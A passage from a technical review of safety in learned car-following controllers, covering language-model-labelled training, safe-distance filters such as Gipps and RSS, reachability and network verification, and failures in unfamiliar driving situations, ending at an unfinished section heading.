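The label error is the mean squared difference between the network's accelerations and the language model's. The sign penalty is the same kind as RACER's, but the final version covers only gap and relative speed because the researchers set the weight for the follower's own speed to zero. The stability penalty is the largest shortfall from the string-stability criterion among the equilibrium states found, so one unstable equilibrium is enough to incur the penalty.

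The tests used recorded lead vehicles from the NGSIM I-80, NGSIM US-101 and HighD datasets, in events lasting at least 30 s. The gap errors below are weighted averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Collisions | Gap error |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on all five answers | 0 | 6.37 m |
| One random answer per state | 0 | 6.33 m |
| Most common answer | 0 | 6.29 m |
| Most common answer, sign penalty | 0 | 5.83 m |
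| Full KIDL, with stability penalty | 0 | 5.59 m |
| IDM fitted to I-80 | 0 | 6.22 m |
| IDM fitted to HighD | 0 | 11.93 m |

KIDL's error is 10% lower than the best IDM's in this comparison. On US-101 and HighD, its error is within about 1% of that of an IDM fitted to the same dataset. On I-80, the fitted IDM is clearly better, with an error of 4.8 m against KIDL's 5.4 m. Taking the most common answer lowered the error by only 1%, while the sign penalty lowered it by 7% and the stability penalty by a further 4%.

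The penalties can't explain the absence of collisions, because the versions without them didn't collide either. The labels are the more likely reason, since they cover short gaps that recordings lack and the prompt asked for safe driving. The plain networks were also at a disadvantage because each had learned from only one dataset, and HighD and NGSIM have different sampling rates.

Copying the language model more exactly did not improve the driving. In a small test on 25 events of 15 s each, the language model itself had a gap error of 4.06 m, compared with 3.78 m for full KIDL, although KIDL's accelerations differed from the language model's by about a third on average. Networks trained on GPT-4o's labels did slightly better than those trained on DeepSeek's, and those trained on GPT-4o-mini's did worst.

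With the sign penalty alone, the network was string unstable at every equilibrium. Adding the stability penalty made it stable at all of them, but somewhat less realistic. The gap error was lowest with a weight of 0.6, but the network was still unstable at that weight, so the researchers chose 0.9. Human traffic is often unstable, so a model can't reproduce it perfectly and also damp every wave. The researchers apparently compared these weights on the same three datasets, which may make the reported error slightly too low.

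They confirmed the result with a simulated line of 100 cars travelling at 5 m/s. The first car slowed at 0.5 m/s² for 3 s and then sped up again. The disturbance grew along the line with the sign penalty alone and shrank with full KIDL. This test was very mild, since the first car lost only 1.5 m/s at little more than jogging speed. The generated states also only cover closing speeds up to 5 m/s, whereas the cars in the motorway example collide at about 13 m/s, so the network has no labels for the final seconds of such an emergency.

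## Limiting the network's output with a safe-distance rule

The derivative penalties in RACER and KIDL act only during training, so nothing corrects the network if it brakes too little in use. A safety filter stays in the finished controller. It computes the highest speed at which the follower could still stop behind a hard-braking leader, and overrides the network when its command would exceed that speed. The protection depends on how well the braking rates, delays and starting gaps assumed by the rule match real conditions.

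### Gipps's rule

Peter Gipps published the best-known rule of this kind in 1981. It rests on the same condition as the stopping margin:

s ≥ vr + v²/(2B) − u²/(2L)

Here r is the follower's reaction time, and B and L are the braking rates of follower and leader. Gipps treated the follower's speed v as the unknown. Multiplying by 2B and rearranging gives a quadratic:

v² + 2Br × v − (2Bs + Bu²/L) ≤ 0

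Its positive solution is the highest safe speed:

safe speed = −Br + √(B²r² + 2Bs + Bu²/L)

In the motorway example, the gap is 30 m, the leader drives at 30 m/s, L is 8 m/s², B is 6 m/s² and r is 1 s. The terms under the root are 36, 360 and 675, which sum to 1,071. The root is 32.7 m/s, and subtracting B times r, or 6 m/s, gives a safe speed of 26.7 m/s. A follower at 30 m/s is therefore 3.3 m/s too fast for its gap.

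Gipps's full formula, which Hou and colleagues print, is stricter. It subtracts a minimum distance from the gap and adds a safety margin of half a reaction time. Even with a minimum distance of zero, it gives 23.8 m/s in the example.

A follower that starts at or below the safe speed can stay there. When it drives exactly at the safe speed and the leader brakes at L, the safe speed falls at a rate of

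B × v / (v + Br)

This is 5 m/s² at 30 m/s and always less than B. The rule therefore never requires the follower to brake harder than it can, as long as the leader brakes no harder than L.

The stopping condition compares only final positions. Jin proves that this is enough to rule out a collision if the follower brakes no harder than its leader, or if it brakes harder but stops later. Neither case applies when the two braking rates in the earlier example are swapped, because the follower then brakes harder and stops first, after 4.75 s rather than the leader's 5 s.

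### The RSS distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal rules for automated driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its safe distance adds one worst-case assumption to the stopping condition, which is that the follower accelerates at its maximum rate A during the reaction time instead of holding its speed.

RSS distance = vr + Ar²/2 + (v + Ar)²/(2B) − u²/(2L)

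If A is 3 m/s², the motorway example requires a gap of 31.5 + 90.75 − 56.25 = 66 m, or a time gap of 2.2 s. Without the extra assumption, it requires 48.75 m.

The assumption covers a controller that is speeding up when the leader brakes and can't change its command for one second. If the total delay is 0.1 s, the RSS distance falls to 23.3 m, compared with 21.75 m without the assumption. When the distance is too short, RSS requires the follower to brake at B or harder after the reaction time.

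### One time step of a filter

At each step, the network receives the state and proposes an acceleration. The filter computes the safe speed from the same state and converts it into a limit:

highest allowed acceleration = (safe speed − current speed) / time step

The car then applies the smaller of the two accelerations, within the limits of its brakes. In the table, both cars travel at 30 m/s, the time step is 0.1 s and the network always outputs +0.5 m/s².

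| Gap | Safe speed | Highest allowed acceleration | Applied acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 31.8 m/s | +18.3 m/s² | +0.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 30.2 m/s | +2.1 m/s² | +0.5 m/s² |
| 48.5 m | 29.96 m/s | −0.4 m/s² | −0.4 m/s² |
| 30 m | 26.7 m/s | −32.7 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

The filter has no effect at a gap of 50 m but controls the car at 48.5 m. At 30 m the car cannot brake hard enough to satisfy the rule within one step, so it brakes as hard as it can.

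A safe-distance rule limits a network that drives too aggressively but doesn't change the gap kept by one that drives too cautiously. The aggressive network ends up at the smallest gap the rule allows, so how accurately it learned human gaps no longer matters much.

### The Gipps-LSTM hybrid

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *A Safety Control Method of Car-Following Trajectory Planning Based on LSTM*, switch between a network and a formula instead of taking the smaller acceleration. At every step, their program imagines that the leader brakes at a fixed rate to a standstill and simulates how the LSTM would respond. If the simulated follower stops in time, the LSTM keeps control. Otherwise a simplified Gipps formula supplies the braking:

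braking = v² / (2 × (s + u²/(2L)))

This is the constant braking that would be just enough to stop the follower behind the stopped leader. The formula does not include a reaction time or a braking limit.

The LSTM was trained on NGSIM and tested on both NGSIM and a drone recording of 200 m of road. The plain LSTM collided in 108 of 1,029 runs on NGSIM and 75 of 625 on the drone data, while the hybrid had no collisions on either dataset.

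Chen, Bai and colleagues also made a leader brake at 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s². The hybrid avoided a collision each time, and its program flagged a potential collision in 47 to 58 time steps per run, compared with 100 to 180 for the plain LSTM. It intervened mostly early on, after which the gap was long enough for the LSTM to continue. In a simulated line of cars, replacing the LSTM with the hybrid raised the average of all TTC values below 10 s from 2.9 to 4.1 s and lowered the average speed by less than 1%. The researchers acknowledge that switching can change the acceleration suddenly.

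A real car would react later than this simulated one, so the evidence for emergencies is weaker than the zero suggests.

### SECRM-2D

*SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) builds the limit into reinforcement learning. Its controller, trained with DDPG, changes lanes as well as following the vehicle ahead. At each 0.1 s step, the safe-speed rule sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the program rescales the network's output to fit between full braking and that limit.

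If a car can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², an output in the middle of the network's range means −1.5 m/s² on an open road. When the rule allows at most −0.4 m/s², the range is rescaled and the same output means −3.2 m/s². Simply taking the smaller of the network's acceleration and the limit would leave the −1.5 m/s² unchanged, because it already satisfies the rule. But the network is trained with the rescaling in place, whereas a filter added after training can put the car into states that did not occur in training.

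The reward contains no collision term. It favours driving at the highest safe speed and penalises jerk, so the safety limit becomes the target. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap at that limit is the distance covered in the reaction time plus a standing distance. Shi and colleagues set the reaction time to 0.1 s. With the 4 m standing distance from one of their tests, a car at 25 m/s would follow at 6.5 m, a time gap of 0.26 s.

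Two emergency-braking tests were run in a traffic simulator. On a loop road, the controlled car could change lanes to avoid a crash. On a model of a freeway near Toronto, the surrounding cars left no room to pass and braked at 3 m/s². The table shows the share of runs with a crash.

| Controller | Loop road | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| SECRM-2D | 0% | 0% |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | 0% | 6% |
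| Gipps with a lane-change rule | 0% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 21% | 24% |

The PPO controller's reward penalises collisions and near-collisions, so the comparison favours a hard limit over a penalty. But the Gipps controller uses the same safe speed as SECRM-2D when following, and it still crashed in 12% of the freeway runs. Shi and colleagues don't explain this. The difference may come from how the two controllers change lanes, in which case the car-following rule alone doesn't explain SECRM-2D's lack of crashes.

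*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* uses a safe distance to choose which of up to 11 networks controls the car. One aim is to avoid the jolts that occur when control passes between a network and a rule.

### Which standard formulas are provably safe

A filter on the network's output needs a safe-distance formula that is itself safe. Jin examined the usual formulas, mainly for a vehicle approaching a stopped leader, and developed a new model in a companion paper.

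| Formula | Does the follower stop in time? | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Newell's, unlimited braking | Yes, by proof | Braked at 18.75 m/s² in one example |
| Newell's, limited braking | Not always | Drove through the leader in one example |
| IDM | Yes, in simulation | Braked from over 1,000 m away, then rolled backwards |
| Gipps's, simplified | Yes, by calculation | Has no solution at some very short spacings |
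| Jin's model | Yes, by proof | Excludes starts that are already emergencies |

Newell's formula sets the speed to the available spacing divided by a desired time gap. With a time gap of 1.6 s, it starts to slow a car travelling at 30 m/s only 48 m before the stopping point. Stopping in that distance requires constant braking at 9.4 m/s², so a version limited to comfortable braking runs into the leader. A property proved for a formula may therefore no longer hold once a realistic braking limit is added.

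The IDM has the opposite problem and brakes earlier than it needs to. A car travelling at 120 km/h needs about 366 m to stop, assuming a 1 s reaction time and comfortable braking of 1.67 m/s². Jin's simulated IDM car began to slow at almost three times that distance.

Jin's own model uses an extended Newell formula while the gap is comfortable. When it isn't, the model calculates the distance available if the leader brakes to a stop, and applies the constant braking needed to stop within it. Jin proves that the follower never collides, never reverses and never exceeds its braking limit. However, Jin assumes in the text that the follower can brake at least as hard as the leader, while one step of the proof requires that the leader can brake at least as hard as the follower. Both conditions hold only when the two vehicles' maximum braking rates are equal.

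The proof's condition holds if the follower brakes at no more than 1.67 m/s² and the leader may brake at up to 8 m/s², but the gap that the model treats as comfortable at 30 m/s is then about 243 m or more. Assuming that the leader also brakes at no more than 1.67 m/s² makes the required gap short, but the proof then doesn't cover an emergency stop.

Hou and colleagues simulated 60 congested sequences, and Gipps's formula was one of the three models that produced no collisions. The optimal velocity model and a variant that also responds to relative speed produced collisions in two sequences, although the researchers had added a safe distance to both models.

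That distance only lowers the target speed at short gaps and doesn't make the follower slow towards that speed any faster. Calibration also reduced the variant's response to relative speed to 0.001, the lowest value allowed, so the two models were almost identical.

Calibration affected Gipps's formula too. The best fit gave the follower a braking rate of 10 m/s², more than the 9 m/s² of an emergency stop on a dry road. For a safety filter, engineers need to measure the braking rate on the car instead of fitting it to recorded gaps.

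### Reachability analysis

The stopping condition covers only the case where the leader brakes to a standstill, whereas reachability analysis covers everything the leader could do within given limits. It treats following as a game in which the leader always picks the acceleration that will make the gap smallest, and the follower's controller responds. The value of a state is the smallest gap that the leader can force from that state. If the value is zero or less, the leader can force a collision.

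A program finds these states by working backwards. It starts with all states in which the gap is zero and adds every state from which the leader can force the cars into that set a moment later. It repeats this step until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the safe set. In continuous time, the same procedure becomes a partial differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid.

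*Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (Chou, Gibson and colleagues, 2021) applied this to FollowerStopper, a hand-written controller that had smoothed stop-and-go waves on a circular track at up to 8 m/s. The controller divides gaps into zones. In the shortest zone it commands a stop, in the next it commands a speed no higher than the leader's, and beyond that it moves towards its own desired speed. The zone boundaries grow with the closing speed but not with the follower's own speed.

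The researchers set the acceleration limits using more than 1,100 miles of recordings from one driver at speeds up to 30 m/s, then computed the safe set over gap, relative speed and follower speed. Every recorded state fell inside this set, so according to the model, FollowerStopper could have taken over at any recorded moment without a collision.

In simulations behind recorded lead vehicles, the model didn't collide. But it followed at about 5 m in a low-speed run and stayed very close at high speed, while the human driver left more room. Chou and colleagues considered this undesirable because it leaves little time to respond to unexpected events.

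They therefore changed the definition of failure from a gap of zero to a time gap below 0.4 s, the shortest in their recordings. FollowerStopper failed under this definition. They then added the distance travelled in 0.4, 1.2 and 1.8 s to the three zone boundaries, and the modified version passed. In simulation, its gaps grew with speed, much like the driver's. They did not test it on a road.

At 30 m/s, a time gap of 0.4 s is 12 m, far below the 48.75 m in the stopping calculation. Such a gap can count as safe because the analysis assumes that the leader brakes only within limits estimated from ordinary driving. The model includes a lag between the follower's commanded and actual speed, but no delay in detecting the leader's braking.

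### Verifying the network itself

A filter makes it unnecessary to know what the network will do. Formal verification tries to establish what the network will do in every state in a chosen range, not just in a sample of test cases.

Suppose a small network has one unit that computes max(0, 4 − 0.1 × gap + 0.5 × closing speed), and the network outputs an acceleration of −1.5 times that value. For gaps between 30 and 32 m and closing speeds between 0 and 2 m/s, the unit's value lies between 0.8 and 2. The acceleration therefore lies between −3 and −1.2 m/s², so the network brakes in all of these states.

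To verify a whole drive, a program puts this range of accelerations into the equations of motion to get a range of possible next states, and repeats the calculation for each step. If no range includes an unsafe state, the controller is safe for all the starting states. The ranges tend to grow, because simple bounds combine extreme values that can't occur together. Verification programs therefore split a range that is too wide and check the parts separately, a method called branch and bound.

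The standard test case is an adaptive cruise controller from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, a follower must hold a set speed of 30 m/s and keep a safe distance from a leader that brakes abruptly. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 units, and its inputs are the set speed, a time gap of 1.4 s, the follower's speed, the distance to the leader and the relative speed.

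In the competition's usual version, the leader brakes at 2 m/s². For 5 s, the follower must stay back at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 s, which comes to 52 m at 30 m/s. A proof for this case covers every starting state in the specified range, but not an emergency stop at 8 m/s². *Closing the Loop* also advances time in fixed steps with a simple update rule, so its proofs apply to that approximation of the car's motion.

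The newest results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which included a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark. In each instance, a program tries to prove that a network satisfies a stated property over a range of inputs, or to find a counterexample.

| Program | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 34 | 16 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 |
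| PyRAT | 32 | 17 |
| N2V | 23 | 16 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 |

No program received a penalty for a wrong answer. At least 17 instances therefore have a counterexample, although violating a stated property does not necessarily mean a collision. The best program settled 50 instances and the weakest 19, so a failed proof may reflect the program's limits rather than a fault in the controller.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step of a proof. The paper cites Loos, Platzer and Nistor's earlier formal proof for adaptive cruise control.

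### When the assumptions are wrong

Suppose a filter keeps the follower exactly 48.75 m behind the leader, the required gap at 30 m/s, but a wet road reduces the follower's braking from 6 to 4 m/s². If the leader has better tyres and still brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at about 17 m/s (62 km/h). If the leader's braking also falls by a third, the follower still hits it at about 9 m/s.

The assumed braking rate of the leader matters as much. Chen, Bai and colleagues fitted this rate to recordings and got 3.2 m/s² for NGSIM. Suppose their formula controls a follower 30 m behind a leader, both travelling at 30 m/s, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The formula first commands braking at only 2.6 m/s². The commanded braking increases as the leader slows and reaches 6 m/s² after about 2.4 s, but by then the follower needs 8.6 m/s² to stop in time. Constant braking at 5.2 m/s² from the start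 would have been enough.

Shi and colleagues state that their guarantee requires accurate estimates of reaction times and braking rates. If the car 6.5 m behind its leader at 25 m/s reacts after 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s, it travels 12.5 m before braking and, if both cars brake at 8 m/s², hits the leader at a closing speed of about 4 m/s. Tests in simulation can miss the effect of such delays. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, for example, takes the other cars' positions directly from the simulator, without radar or cameras.

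The guarantees also require the follower to start at or below its safe speed. In the motorway example, it is already above that speed. If the leader keeps going at 30 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² brings the follower below the safe speed in about half a second. Braking at 2 m/s² takes about 1.5 s, and an emergency stop by the leader in that time could still cause a crash. Harder braking shortens that period but gives the driver behind less time to react.

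A follower that has made no error can still end up above the safe speed when another vehicle cuts in. If a car merges 15 m ahead at 28 m/s, the safe speed drops to 22.4 m/s, and a follower at 30 m/s is 7.6 m/s too fast. RSS assigns responsibility for a resulting crash to a driver who cuts in too closely, but the follower still can't stop in time if the new leader brakes hard. SECRM-2D checks the gaps ahead and behind before its own lane changes, but this doesn't prevent other drivers from making unsafe ones.

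Longer gaps give other drivers more room to merge. If a 5 m car travelling at the follower's speed moves into the middle of a 66 m RSS gap, the follower is left 30.5 m behind its new leader and has to drop back 35.5 m. This takes about 18 s if it drives 2 m/s slower than the leader. If another car merges every 15 s, the follower never regains its safe distance. None of these studies measured how often drivers fill such gaps. Shortening the total delay to 0.3 s reduces the problem by cutting the RSS distance in this example from 66 m to about 32 m.

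## Performance in situations missing from the training data

Training constrains a network's output only in states that resemble the training examples. In other states, the output depends on the network's structure and the weights training happened to reach, and how badly the network fails depends on what is new about the situation. The error on held-out recordings doesn't measure these failures, because those recordings lack the same situations as the training data.

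### Five kinds of novelty

A car-following model trained in one country can be wrong in another even when every input is within its usual range, because drivers there keep different gaps at the same speed. *UniTraj* (2024) compared models that predict vehicles' paths and found that every model was clearly less accurate on datasets other than the one it was trained on. One model also became less accurate when only the city changed.

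*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports collision rates for SparseDrive, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. When the network was trained only on data from Boston, 0.01% of its planned paths led to a collision there, compared with 0.10 to 0.51% in three parts of Singapore. Adjusting the network during the test removed between 8 and 46% of the increase. Cars in Singapore drive on the left, so moving there from Boston is a larger change than most car-following models would face.

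At unfamiliar speeds, a network has to extrapolate how braking distance grows with speed. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 30 m to stop from 50 km/h and 77 m from 90 km/h. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a network that was trained on urban streets and then drove in traffic at up to 90 km/h. Its input is an overhead image that encodes speeds as pixel values, so the higher speeds produced values it had never received. The image also reaches only 96 m ahead, which leaves 19 m to spare when the car stops from 90 km/h behind a stationary object.

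When another car cuts in, the gap can drop from 40 m to 15 m in a single time step. A network without memory then has to brake correctly at a gap that drivers rarely keep at that speed. An LSTM also receives an inconsistent history, in which the gap shrinks by 25 m in 0.1 s although the closing speed is perhaps 2 m/s. Clearing the history removes the inconsistency, but the network must then wait for a full window of new data or use an invented one.

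When the object ahead is stationary, the closing speed equals the follower's own speed. Drivers following a moving leader rarely close in at more than a few metres per second, so on a motorway the closing speed can be several times larger than in most training examples. An unusual object adds a different problem for systems that use cameras, because they must first recognise that something is in the way. A pure car-following model doesn't perform this step, since other software supplies the gap and speeds.

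The remaining case is a leader that brakes harder than any in the data. This is the emergency that the stopping margin describes, and it shows most clearly how much safety depends on how a network extrapolates.

### A leader that brakes at 8 m/s²

Many networks use ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks trained under simplified conditions, the output soon becomes linear outside the training data along any direction from the origin. Deeper and wider networks behaved the same way in experiments. As *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains, such a network can therefore extrapolate a linear relationship correctly if its training examples are varied enough, but it gets most curved relationships wrong.

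The deceleration a car needs to avoid hitting an obstacle rises with the square of the closing speed. At a distance of 100 m, it is 0.5 m/s² for a closing speed of 10 m/s and 4.5 m/s² for 30 m/s. A network that had learned this relationship perfectly up to 10 m/s and extrapolated linearly from there would brake at only 2.5 m/s² at 30 m/s.

Other units extrapolate differently. Networks built from tanh units flatten to a constant, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). Recurrent networks that run on their own outputs extrapolate reasonably well, but only while the recent past predicts what comes next, which it doesn't when the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. A network also may not extrapolate the way its individual units do. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is nearly flat for large negative inputs and nearly straight for large positive ones, yet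 a GELU network measured in *Exactness at Inference* diverged in both directions.

Now suppose that no leader in the training data brakes harder than 3 m/s², and that a network has learned this rule exactly:

acceleration = 0.05 × (gap − 2 × speed) + 0.5 × (leader's speed − speed)

The follower starts 60 m behind its leader, with both cars at 30 m/s. If the leader brakes to a standstill at 3 m/s², the closing speed rises to just under 6 m/s and the follower's braking to just under 3 m/s². The training data therefore contain no higher closing speeds or harder braking.

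When a leader brakes at 8 m/s², the network's inputs reflect the braking only through changes in the gap and the closing speed, whose values are ordinary at first. The closing speed passes 6 m/s after 0.94 s, when the follower is still driving at 28.5 m/s. Behind the leader that braked at 3 m/s², the closing speed was only 3.3 m/s at the same follower speed. The combination of inputs is therefore new before any single input leaves its range.

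The three networks in the table differ only at closing speeds above 6 m/s. None has a reaction delay.

| Response above 6 m/s | Hardest braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the same slope | 6.8 m/s² | Stops just short of the leader |
| Continues at half the slope | 5.8 m/s² | Hits the leader at 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) |
| Braking stays at 3 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | Hits the leader at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |

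All three would have the same error on every recording with gentle braking, so neither training nor testing on such data can distinguish them. The flat response is a realistic possibility because some researchers limit the network's output to the range of accelerations in their recordings. With a limit of 3 m/s², a follower would hit the leader at 14 m/s even if it braked as hard as the limit allowed from the instant the leader began braking.

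### From German motorways to US freeways

Wang, Ma and colleagues ran the clearest test of how well models perform on a different road from the one they were trained on. They trained SSP-DMGTimeNet, their model that predicts a line of five cars together, and several other networks on 62,183 samples from the German HighD recordings, each requiring a 3 s forecast. They kept only stretches in which the first car's speed varied more than usual, and held back ten of the 60 recordings for testing.

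They then ran the same models on 4,000 samples from each of two NGSIM freeways in California, US-101 and I-80, without further training. The table gives the average size of the speed error in m/s. The interaction-aware LSTM also receives information about neighbouring cars, and the hybrid combines an LSTM with the IDM.

| Model | HighD | US-101 | I-80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction-aware LSTM | 0.10 | 3.34 | 3.72 |
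| Transformer | 0.16 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| LSTM | 0.21 | 2.33 | 2.15 |
| SSP-DMGTimeNet | 0.35 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| IDM | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Hybrid of LSTM and IDM | 0.56 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Optimal velocity model | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Optimal velocity model with relative speed | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The interaction-aware LSTM was the most accurate model in Germany and the least accurate in California, where its error was more than 30 times as large. If an error of 3.3 m/s lasted the full 3 s, the predicted position would be off by 10 m. The IDM was the most accurate model on both US freeways, although its error roughly doubled. The two optimal velocity formulas had the largest errors in Germany but the smallest after the IDM in California.

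SSP-DMGTimeNet lost much less accuracy than the two LSTMs. But its US errors are almost the same as the ordinary Transformer's, so its special design features don't seem to have helped it predict speeds on new roads.

The way the researchers prepared the inputs may explain part of the networks' decline. They rescaled each input using averages from HighD, even for the US data. NGSIM traffic is much slower than HighD traffic, so the networks received unusually low speed values. The inputs also include each car's absolute position along the road. HighD covers about 420 m of road, while Wang, Jia and colleagues give the length of the US-101 section as 640 m, so some US-101 positions may have been higher than any in the training data. The formulas don't use absolute position and need no rescaling.

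The IDM's result also needs some caution, because the researchers assumed for the formulas that the first car would hold its speed for 3 s, whereas the main networks had to predict its motion. This assumption is fairly safe on any road over such a short time. It can't fully explain the IDM's result, however, because an earlier version of their network used the same assumption and had an error of 1.3 m/s on US-101. The comparison doesn't include a forecast that left all five speeds unchanged, which would have shown how much the IDM's response to the gap contributed.

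Formulas don't always transfer accurately either. In the KIDL study by Wang, Jia and colleagues, an IDM fitted to I-80 had a gap error of 4.8 m there and 6.5 m on HighD. An IDM fitted to US-101 had an error of 7 m there but averaged 13.6 m over the three datasets. None of the fitted IDMs collided, so a formula's braking term can still prevent collisions when its parameters are wrong for a new road. The platoon study can't show this difference between accuracy and safety, because its 3 s forecasts from recorded starting points are too short to test whether a follower keeps a safe gap, and the researchers didn't count collisions.

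### Predictions more stable than real traffic

Wang, Ma and colleagues also tested whether speed fluctuations grew along the predicted line of cars. They removed the slow trend from each car's speed and divided the size of the remaining fluctuations by that of a car further ahead. They counted a sample as unstable if any of these ratios, overall or at a single frequency, exceeded 1 by more than a set tolerance.

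The next table covers only samples in which the real first car's speed fluctuated noticeably. HighD had 62 of these, US-101 had 3,665 and I-80 had 3,485.

| Share of unstable samples | HighD | US-101 | I-80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP-DMGTimeNet | 0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Other networks | 83 to 100% | 89 to 96% | 87 to 97% |
| Real traffic | 94% | 99% | 98% |

The stability that the researchers trained into the network carried over almost completely to the US roads. But that stability is wrong as a prediction of human driving, because nearly all the real lines of cars fail the same test. The other networks' percentages are closer to reality. On HighD, those percentages come from only 11 to 24 samples per network, because the predicted first car usually moved too smoothly for the sample to count.

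The amplification ratio is a flawed measure. Its largest value in the real I-80 traffic was 443,271, which can only come from dividing by a fluctuation close to zero. A network can also lower the ratio by making the first car's speed fluctuate more, instead of steadying the speeds of the later cars. The HighD results show some sign of this. The real first car's speed fluctuated noticeably in 62 of the 1,847 test samples, but the speed SSP-DMGTimeNet predicted for that car did so in all of them. The network's speed error was also smaller for the last car (0.22 m/s) than for the whole line (0.35 m/s).

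When the researchers trained the network on lines of seven cars instead of five, the share of unstable samples on HighD rose from 0.65% to 25%. These figures cover all samples in which the predicted first car fluctuated enough to be included.

### Language models as drivers

A language model's training text describes emergency stops and cut-ins even if no traffic dataset contains them. This was part of the appeal of *GenFollower*, in which GPT-4 had no collisions in 100 Waymo events without any training on car-following data. The older GPT-3.5 collided in eight of the events, and in six after further training on 50 examples. With only 100 events, GPT-4's true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%.

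The test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar situations, because the events were ordinary driving. GPT-4 had to reason in words and then give a new speed for every half second of driving. Chen, Peng and colleagues, who built the car-following model, give no response time and leave real-time use to future work. At 30 m/s, a car travels 15 m in half a second, and it would travel 150 m while waiting for a reply that took 5 s.

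Wang, Jia and colleagues avoided this delay in KIDL by training a small network on a language model's answers. Others still use the language model during driving but limit its role. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) simulates traffic at speeds of up to 12 m/s. The language model proposes a change of speed, the IDM limits the resulting acceleration, and a separate rule cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s if the gap falls below 0.2 m. Any safety in this arrangement comes largely from the IDM and the rule.

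*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) tested small language models as the only driver on a simulated highway. The models often chose to slow down or do nothing, even with clear room ahead, and the configuration that drove fastest had the lowest success rate. Avoiding collisions by slowing down or doing nothing is not a useful sign that a model understands traffic.

Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) compared LLMs with human drivers more closely in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*. In their simulation, two cars approach a point where their lanes merge, neither has priority, and each driver controls only the acceleration. The researchers ran 110 trials with OpenAI's o3 and 110 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking the model for a new plan once per simulated second.

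| Driver | Collisions | Average gap at the merge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8% | 3.85 m |
| o3 | 0% | 9.28 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.5% | 3.84 m |

Gemini matched the human average gap to within a centimetre but collided nine times as often. The average excludes trials that ended in a collision, so it could hardly have revealed the problem. Removing the instruction to drive like a human cut Gemini's collisions to 14.5%, and removing its previous plan from the prompt cut them to 16.4%. Removing the previous plan increased o3's collisions, however, so a prompt that makes one language model safer may make another less safe. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but each would need the same check.

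Response time is becoming less of an obstacle. *RT-VLA* (2026) describes a small network trained to copy SimLingo, a larger model that drives from camera images and can describe its decisions in words. The smaller model ran 7.9 times faster than SimLingo when it also produced language and 44.8 times faster when it only drove, with comparable driving scores. Those scores come from Bench2Drive, a benchmark whose simulated situations resemble the training data, so they don't show whether either model can handle unfamiliar situations.

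### Fail2Drive and the cues that didn't transfer

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested SimLingo and six other learned driving systems in situations missing from their training. These systems steer as well as brake, and most work from camera images. The researchers built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a new situation and the other contains a familiar one or none. Any drop in score on the route with the new situation therefore measures the effect of that situation.

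Across the seven systems, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average relative to the familiar routes. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. The success rate of PlanT 2.0, which receives exact object positions from the simulator instead of images, fell from 85.0% to 58.0%.

Gerstenecker and colleagues compared the effects of different changes using a score that combines the success rate with a driving score that accounts for traffic violations. For the four strongest systems, this score fell by 7% when the systems had to slow down or stop for something that looked different, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. It fell by 34% when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and by 54% when the situation required behaviour that was rare in training.

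Some individual cases show what the systems had relied on:

| Change | System | Familiar score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians walk ahead in the lane | SimLingo | 98.5 | 19.7 |
| Roadworks without traffic cones | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Roadworks without the main warning sign | TransFuser++ | 33.2 | 0 |
| A wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road on it | All four | about 100 | 0 |

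PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of the roadworks as input but did not avoid them when the cones were absent. It had apparently learned to react to cones, which always accompanied an obstacle in training. TransFuser++ measures distances with a laser scanner and still drove into the wall. Better measurements alone would not have corrected either failure.

The pedestrian case is closest to car following because the system only has to slow down and stay behind something that moves. SimLingo collided in 87% of these runs and sometimes described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. A pure car-following model would treat a pedestrian as a very slow leader, if other software supplied the gap and speed. The large closing speed, rather than the pedestrian's appearance, would make the case difficult for it.

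Fail2Drive also includes a scenario in which the leader brakes suddenly with its brake lights off. It belongs to the group in which scores fell by only 7%, but the researchers don't report its result separately. The leader also brakes suddenly in the familiar version, but with its lights on, so the comparison tests whether a system needs the lights, not whether it can handle unusually hard braking. The steering failures matter little for car-following models, which don't steer.

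### CriticalScenes and training on generated danger

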